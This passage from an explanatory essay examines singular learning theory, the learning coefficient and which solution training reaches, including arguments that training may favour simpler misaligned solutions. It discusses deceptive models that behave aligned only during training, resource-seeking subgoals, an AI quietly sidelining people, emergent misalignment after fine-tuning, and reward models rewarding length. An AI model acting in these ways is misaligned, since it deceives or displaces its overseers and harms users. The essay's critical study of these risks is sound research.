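The free energy formula may explain this, because a posterior favours a simpler but slightly less accurate solution until there are enough examples. If the λ of ridge regression is 100 lower than that of the more accurate solution, the posterior switches to the latter at about 1.4 million sequences for a loss gap of 0.001, and at about 17 million for a gap of 0.0001. More rules make the gap smaller, so ridge regression, the general solution, should last longer. This explanation is an analogy, because it treats training time as if it were the number of examples.

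Other researchers had already reported the switch, so the theory did not predict it. Carroll and colleagues did predict how λ would vary with M, and then estimated λ, but only in fully trained networks. The estimate for the memorizing solution rose with M and passed the estimate for ridge regression near the values of M where the temporary ridge phase begins. They were surprised that it stopped rising above 32 rules.

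The theory also doesn't explain the networks that stay at ridge regression. Memorizing always has the lower loss, so a Bayesian learner would eventually switch to memorizing however many rules there are. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that training may follow a different, unknown principle. They call this principle "dynamic internal model selection" and expect both loss and λ to be major factors in it.

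### Grokking runs the other way

In grokking, a network moves from a memorizing solution with a higher estimate of λ to a generalizing one with a lower estimate. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, compared the estimates for memorizing and generalizing networks they had already trained. They did not predict which solution training would reach.

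*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* adds a forecast of the final λ. It uses networks with one hidden layer of K neurons that square their input, trained on addition modulo p. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. As in a ReLU network, each neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, so only 3p − 1 of these 3p numbers are independent. Under some technical conditions, each contributes ½, which gives

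λ = ½K(3p − 1).

The estimates for the solution that training reached grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but this doesn't explain why training left the memorizing solution.

The claim that the rule has the lower λ rests on the estimates, because the paper's formulas do not settle the question. The main run used p = 53 and K = 1,024, or about 163,000 weights. For these values, the formula above gives 80,896 and the one for memorizing gives between 2,783 and 27,136, which would make memorizing the simpler solution. But the comparison is unfair, because the memorizing formula holds the incoming weights fixed and counts only the outgoing ones. According to the paper, the final λ can also be lower than its formula gives if the network uses fewer than K distinct neurons.

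Averaged over 100 runs, the estimate λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed, although the sampler used only training data. The Hessian trace behaved almost the same way until the end of the transition, so λ̂ was no better a sign of the transition than ordinary curvature. Afterwards, λ̂ kept falling while the trace rose.

The theory also doesn't explain the first half of grokking. If memorizing has the same training loss as generalizing and a higher λ, the main terms of the free energy formula never favour it, so they give no reason to expect a posterior to start there. Carroll and colleagues say that their trade-off doesn't account for a move to lower complexity, although smaller terms in the formula might. The basin-selection paper uses λ to identify which solution a Bayesian learner prefers, and treats when SGD reaches that solution as a separate question about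 training dynamics.

### Steering between two algorithms

*Patterning* tests most directly whether λ influences selection. It tries to change what networks learn by changing the λ of the competing solutions. The networks are transformers with 3 layers and 4 attention heads that classify sequences of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data leave out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so two algorithms fit the data perfectly. "Nested" checks that the brackets pair up properly, and "Equal-Count" only compares the totals. The omitted sequences show which one a network has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

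The researchers estimated how giving each training example more weight would change λ at each solution. To do this, they measured how the loss on that example varies with the average loss as the random sampler used to estimate λ changes the model's weights. Examples that raise λ much more for one algorithm than for the other should push training towards the other. The researchers found two kinds of example for which this difference was large, and generated more of each. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one type and mostly run below a balance of zero. Both algorithms reject both kinds, so the new examples are consistent with either.

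They then trained 100 networks on each dataset. The last column of the table shows the average share of omitted sequences that the networks rejected, which is near 100% for Nested and near zero for Equal-Count.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Omitted sequences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" examples | Raise it for Nested | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
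| With "almost equal" examples | Raise it for Equal-Count | Fell for both, much more for Nested | 49.7% |

Both shifts in selection went in the direction predicted before retraining, and the first was almost total. The reasoning behind the second prediction was wrong, though, because the new examples lowered λ for Nested instead of raising it for Equal-Count. The paper suggests this happened because its method assumes very small changes to the data, and these changes were large.

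The experiment does not isolate λ as the cause, because the new examples also change the gradients from the first step of training, which could favour one algorithm for reasons unrelated to λ. For example, a network can reject "(())))" just by counting, so adding such sequences may reward counting. A good control would add examples that are equally hard to classify but leave the difference in λ unchanged.

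Training on the original data also produced networks of both kinds, which is hard to explain with a theory based on the posterior. If we read the 31% as roughly a 70–30 split, then with 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, a posterior gives those odds only if the two λs differ by less than 0.1. Either the two algorithms have almost exactly the same λ, or the smaller terms nearly cancel the difference, or training favors one algorithm over the other much less strongly than a posterior would.

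*Patterning* also includes an experiment on a language model with 3 million weights, but it concerns how strongly one mechanism develops, not a choice between solutions that fit equally well. The mechanism is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated phrase by copying what followed it last time. The circuit almost never formed when training ignored the words most closely tied to it, and it formed sooner when training counted those words two or four times.

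Among these studies, the bracket classifier, with 3 layers and 4 attention heads, is the largest model for which researchers used λ to forecast a choice between equally good solutions. Carroll and colleagues' transformers, with 2.65 million weights, are the largest in which λ helped explain a switch between two known solutions. Researchers have estimated λ in language models with billions of weights, but they did not use those estimates to forecast which solution training would reach.

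### A posterior has no starting point

A posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, whereas the solution gradient descent finds also depends on where it starts and how it moves. The earlier model ux₁ + vx₂, with u = p² and v = q², shows how much the start and the movement can matter. Its solutions satisfy u + 2v = 1, so they form the oval p² + 2q² = 1. Since λ is ½ everywhere on the oval, it can't distinguish between these solutions.

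Stretching q by √2 turns the oval into a circle and the low-loss strip around it into a ring of even width. With a prior that is uniform in p and q, the posterior therefore spreads evenly around the circle. Its average prediction for the new input (1, 0) is 0.5, and there is only a 9% chance that v is within 0.01 of 0.5. The result of gradient descent with very small steps depends on the starting point, while the posterior does not. From p = q = 0.01, gradient descent always ends at v ≈ 0.496 and predicts 0.007. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, it ends at v ≈ 0.01 and predicts 0.98.

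Step size also matters, because large steps rule out solutions with high curvature, while a posterior does not. Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. The kernel never produced the functions that made up about a third of SGD's results. They think the tiny steps may be the reason.

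*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes SGD as learning simple functions before complex ones. A posterior can show a similar progression as the number of examples grows, but for a fixed dataset it is a single distribution with no order of learning. If training first reaches a simple solution that fits the data, it may stay there regardless of how much probability the posterior gives to other solutions.

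The best theoretical argument that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner is based on its noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant step size eventually keeps moving around an optimum, and that with suitable settings the distribution of its weights approximates a posterior. In a valley with curvature h, the variance of the weight around the bottom is about ηs²/(2h), where η is the step size and s² is the variance of the gradient noise. With n examples, the posterior variance is 1/(nh). The two variances match if η = 2/(ns²), so a single step size can match them in every direction only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

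SGD's noise can disappear when the model fits the training data perfectly. In the two-weight model, the gradient for every training example is zero wherever ab = 1, so SGD stops at the first solution it reaches, while a posterior spreads along the whole curve. Even where the noise persists, the match between SGD and the posterior applies to movement around one optimum, and reaching a distant one could take far longer than any training run.

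## Arguments from basins to misaligned behaviour

Some alignment researchers use the free energy formula to argue that training may produce a model its designers did not intend, even when the training data describe the intended behaviour correctly. The argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues has five steps:

1. An intended and an unintended solution fit the training data almost equally well, with a slightly lower loss for the intended one.
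2. The unintended solution is simpler, in the sense that its learning coefficient, λ, is lower.
3. A Bayesian posterior prefers the simpler solution until there are enough examples to outweigh the difference in λ.
4. As gradient training goes on, its preference shifts in roughly the way the posterior's does as examples accumulate.
5. Training may therefore reach the unintended solution, and may stop there.

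Watanabe's theorem supports only the step about the posterior.

### How long the posterior prefers the simpler solution

Suppose the simpler solution's λ is lower by Δλ and its loss is higher by ΔL per example. After n examples, the logarithm of the posterior odds in its favour is about

Δλ · log n − ΔL · n,

so the posterior prefers it as long as n / log n is below Δλ / ΔL. With a λ gap of 50 and a loss gap of 0.01, that ratio is 5,000 and the crossover comes near 54,500 examples. The switch is abrupt. At 54,000 examples the odds are about 126 to 1 for the simpler solution, and at 55,000 they are about 70 to 1 against it.

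A loss gap of 0.001 moves the crossover to about 671,000 examples. If the loss gap is zero, there is no crossover, and more data of the same kind never helps. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives the example of a deceptive model, which behaves exactly like an aligned one during training and differently afterwards.

The calculation leaves out the smaller terms of the formula, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues assume cancel, but they may not. In the example, the logarithm of the odds peaks at 376, at 5,000 examples. With a standard normal prior, the intended solution gains that much if the sum of its squared weights is 752 lower than the other solution's. In a network with a million weights of typical size 1, that is less than 0.1% of the total. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*,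 note that a different prior can delay such a switch or remove it.

Dataset size matters too. With 10 trillion examples, even a λ gap of a million can outweigh a loss gap only if that loss gap is below about 0.000003. With 6,000 examples, a common size for fine-tuning experiments, a λ gap of 50 outweighs a loss gap of up to 0.07. The argument is therefore more plausible for fine-tuning on small datasets, or for behaviour that few training examples test, than for what a model learns from most of its pretraining data.

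### Whether the unintended solution is simpler

Nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same large model, and the mathematics does not imply that the misaligned version is simpler. As Skalse's objection showed, λ depends on how a model's weights map to functions.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue informally that human values involve many special rules, edge cases and fine moral distinctions, so a model might need fewer effective weights for a shortcut that complies with thousands of pages of instructions on most training inputs than for the values themselves. They add that developers who prune or round a model's weights to run it on a phone give up some accuracy for lower complexity, which could favour the shortcut further.

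The training data may also contain strong patterns that nobody wants a model to act on. Some subgoals, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal, so a model may learn them thoroughly. Another example is the "Queen's dilemma", in which a highly capable system learns that people make worse decisions than it does and gradually sidelines them without openly contradicting them.

Some arguments support the opposite view. Pretraining data contains a great deal about what people want, so a pretrained model may need few additional weights to produce the intended behaviour. A deceptive model has to represent the intended behaviour and also detect when to depart from it, which seems more complicated than behaving well. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves find it surprising how well fine-tuning turns text predictors into assistants, although they add that further training easily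 undoes its safety effects. Nobody has turned the arguments on either side into estimates of λ.

In small networks where researchers have estimated λ, the simpler solution was sometimes the better one. Carroll and colleagues' transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, as in the argument, but in their case the complex solution was the one that failed on new rules.

*Patterning* presents its bracket experiment as a simple demonstration that a posterior can prefer a simpler but less accurate solution. But both algorithms in the experiment fitted the training data perfectly, so it did not test whether training gives up accuracy for simplicity.

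The inference from the posterior to gradient training is just as uncertain, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question". There is also no agreed way to convert training steps into a number of examples, especially when training repeats the same data many times. We therefore cannot use a crossover at 54,500 examples to predict when the switch should happen during training.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

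The nearest test on language models concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that one such model suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. A narrow solution, which writes bad code but otherwise behaves normally, would seem to fit the same training data, which raises the question of why training ends at the broad one.

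In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the question easier to study by producing the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. The smallest version changed only a few layers, and each addition was the product of one column and one row.

In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the broadly misaligned solution with a narrow one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the comparison showed that the broad solution needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's predictions suppressed the broad misbehaviour, but it returned after a little training without the penalty.

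This fits the idea that training prefers solutions that are easier to reach and harder to disturb. But researchers made these measurements already knowing which solution training had reached, so they were explaining the result rather than predicting it. To make a forecast, they would need to measure both solutions for a new dataset before anyone had trained on it normally. Also, neither the size of a weight change nor stability is the same quantity as λ. Both can depend on how the product of LoRA's two factors is split between them, just as sharpness in the two-weight model depends on how the product is split between a and b, so a fair comparison has to use the product.

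Kaczér and colleagues showed that training can reach narrow misbehaviour if the data are slightly different. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of subtly harmful answers, using 5,400 examples from each, and tested it on general questions and on held-out questions from the same domain. In some runs they added 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models had a much higher loss on them than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned.

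| Training data | General questions | With 5% harmless data | Same-domain questions | With 5% harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 52.80 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 52.35 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 18.23 |

The added examples almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour and left the narrow kind intact. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is the same in all four domains. Under the free energy formula, this could happen without any change in λ. The broad solution does badly on the added examples, so its loss is no longer close to that of the narrow one. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that, when two solutions have nearly equal losses, a few well-chosen examples can lead training to the wanted one even if the unwanted one is simpler.

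Fine-tuning on the secure version of the code also raised the rate of misbehaviour on general questions, from 0.08% to 1.34%, so harmful data does not account for all of the broad misbehaviour. Part of the effect may come from the model losing its safety training, rather than from a preference for one of two harmful solutions.

### Looking for a narrow solution

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternative solutions by changing how the step size varies during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. If training could reach a narrow solution this way, one run should have a large advantage over the other in some pairs.

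On 24 test questions, the largest advantage was about 17 points out of 100. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, it was about 2 points, so the 17-point advantage was probably noise. Across the runs, lower training loss went with worse behaviour, and the correlation between training loss and alignment score on the 320 questions was 0.84. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 schedules, with no clear exception.

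These runs may all have ended in the same low-loss region, or in different regions that produce the same broad misbehaviour. The experiment covered one model and one dataset and varied only the schedule. It doesn't contradict the results of Kaczér and colleagues, who reached narrow misbehaviour by changing the data. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring sharpness to future work.

### A forecast without the loss landscape

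Researchers can forecast some of the misbehaviour without measuring the loss landscape. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each test prompt lies from the average training prompt. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

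The figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer with the best correlation. But the correlation held across many layers, and the distances come from the original model. In practice, the method is closer to a forecast than the comparison of weight changes and stability is. It predicts where a fine-tuned model will misbehave, but not which of two equally good solutions training will reach.

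The results also cast doubt on the idea that every harmful dataset leads to one broad, misaligned basin. Li and colleagues extracted the direction in a model's internal activity that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. Earlier work had found this direction to be similar across models trained on different data. For a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction extracted from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%. Changing only the format of the training data, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misbehaviour by 52.5% on average.

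Some published effects may be due more to such surface features than to the content of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples immediately reversed the misalignment, but differences in response length explained most of the reversal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about why narrow data generalize so broadly, and cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. Any theory of which basin training tends to reach therefore has to explain an effect of uncertain size.

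### Curvature around safety training

Two studies use curvature to explain why harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and they appear to disagree. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that aligned behaviour depends on a few sharply curved directions. Fine-tuning may avoid these directions at first, but the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them. Under steady acceleration, the distance moved in a sensitive direction grows as t², where t is training time. The damage grows as the square of that distance, or t⁴, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

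*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), by contrast, reports that alignment makes the safety-related geometry, as measured by the Fisher matrix, flatter than in the baseline model. Harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness again in some later layers, which disrupts the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

Both could be right, since a model can be flatter than its predecessor overall and still have a few steep directions. Either way, the studies describe how easily training damages a model's existing behaviour. They don't estimate λ or compare two solutions that fit the same data equally well, so they cannot show that the misaligned solution has the broader basin.

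### When a model's actions shape its data

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent acts, receives rewards, and learns to repeat the actions that earned them. The agent's behaviour determines which situations it sees, whereas Watanabe's formula assumes independent examples from a fixed source. Elliott and colleagues extended the formula to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, which is the highest average reward any policy (a rule for choosing actions) can earn minus the average reward the agent's policy earns.

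To estimate a policy's regret from episodes recorded under an older policy, they give each episode more weight if the new policy makes it more likely. If an episode consists of three moves to the left, and the probability of moving left has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, the episode counts (0.9/0.5)³ ≈ 5.8 times. The environment's own probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies. With Gₙ(w) for the estimated regret and φ(w) for the prior, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nGₙ(w)). Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy around a solution w₀ is then

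nGₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms.

The crossover rule is therefore the same as before, with regret in place of loss and episodes in place of examples.

The theorem requires that no episode can earn more than the best possible average from its starting point. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy, but not in a game with lucky wins. For a policy that is only locally best, the theorem also requires a condition on how much the estimates vary. A simple, misaligned policy with higher regret is only locally best, so the theorem does not automatically cover the case that matters most for the argument.

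The crossover also depends on the units of reward. With a λ gap of 200 and a regret gap of 0.05, it occurs at about 43,000 episodes. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy and λ unchanged but moves the crossover to about 3,200 episodes. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the loss has natural units because it is the logarithm of a probability. Here the reward scale is a choice, so the formula gives the order in which policies are preferred, but not a fixed number of episodes at which the preference changes.

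Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The reward shrank by 2% for each extra step. Agents in this setting typically went through three stages. The table gives the average estimates of λ over 25 trained networks.

| Stage | Behaviour | Estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
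|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Each time training entered a new stage, regret fell abruptly and the estimate of λ rose, as Elliott and colleagues had predicted. An agent whose training stopped in the second stage would head for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the agent never learns to do anything else, because the training data don't distinguish the two goals.

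This is an example of a simpler, unintended policy that comes before the intended one, and the rise in λ was predicted in advance. However, earlier experiments on supervised learning had shown the same pattern, and almost any theory would predict that an agent that starts out knowing nothing will probably learn simple behaviour first. Elliott and colleagues also chose the main setting because it produced the most runs with all three stages. In some other settings, where delay was penalised less, the agents skipped the corner stage.

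The formula also predicts a longer first stage when delay reduces reward only slightly, because random moves up and left then have only slightly more regret than heading straight for the corner. The agents did stay in that stage longer, but a smaller difference in reward also produces a weaker gradient, so ordinary gradient descent would be slow to leave the first stage even if λ had no influence.

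Elliott and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning applies to reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. A rule such as "longer answers are better" is simpler than a full account of quality. If it fits the comparisons nearly as well, the formula favours it, and a language model trained on those scores then amplifies the error. Researchers have observed reward models that are biased towards long answers, but the explanation through λ is untested. Testing it would require estimating λ for a reward model that relies on length and for one that scores quality, both with nearly the same loss on the same comparisons.
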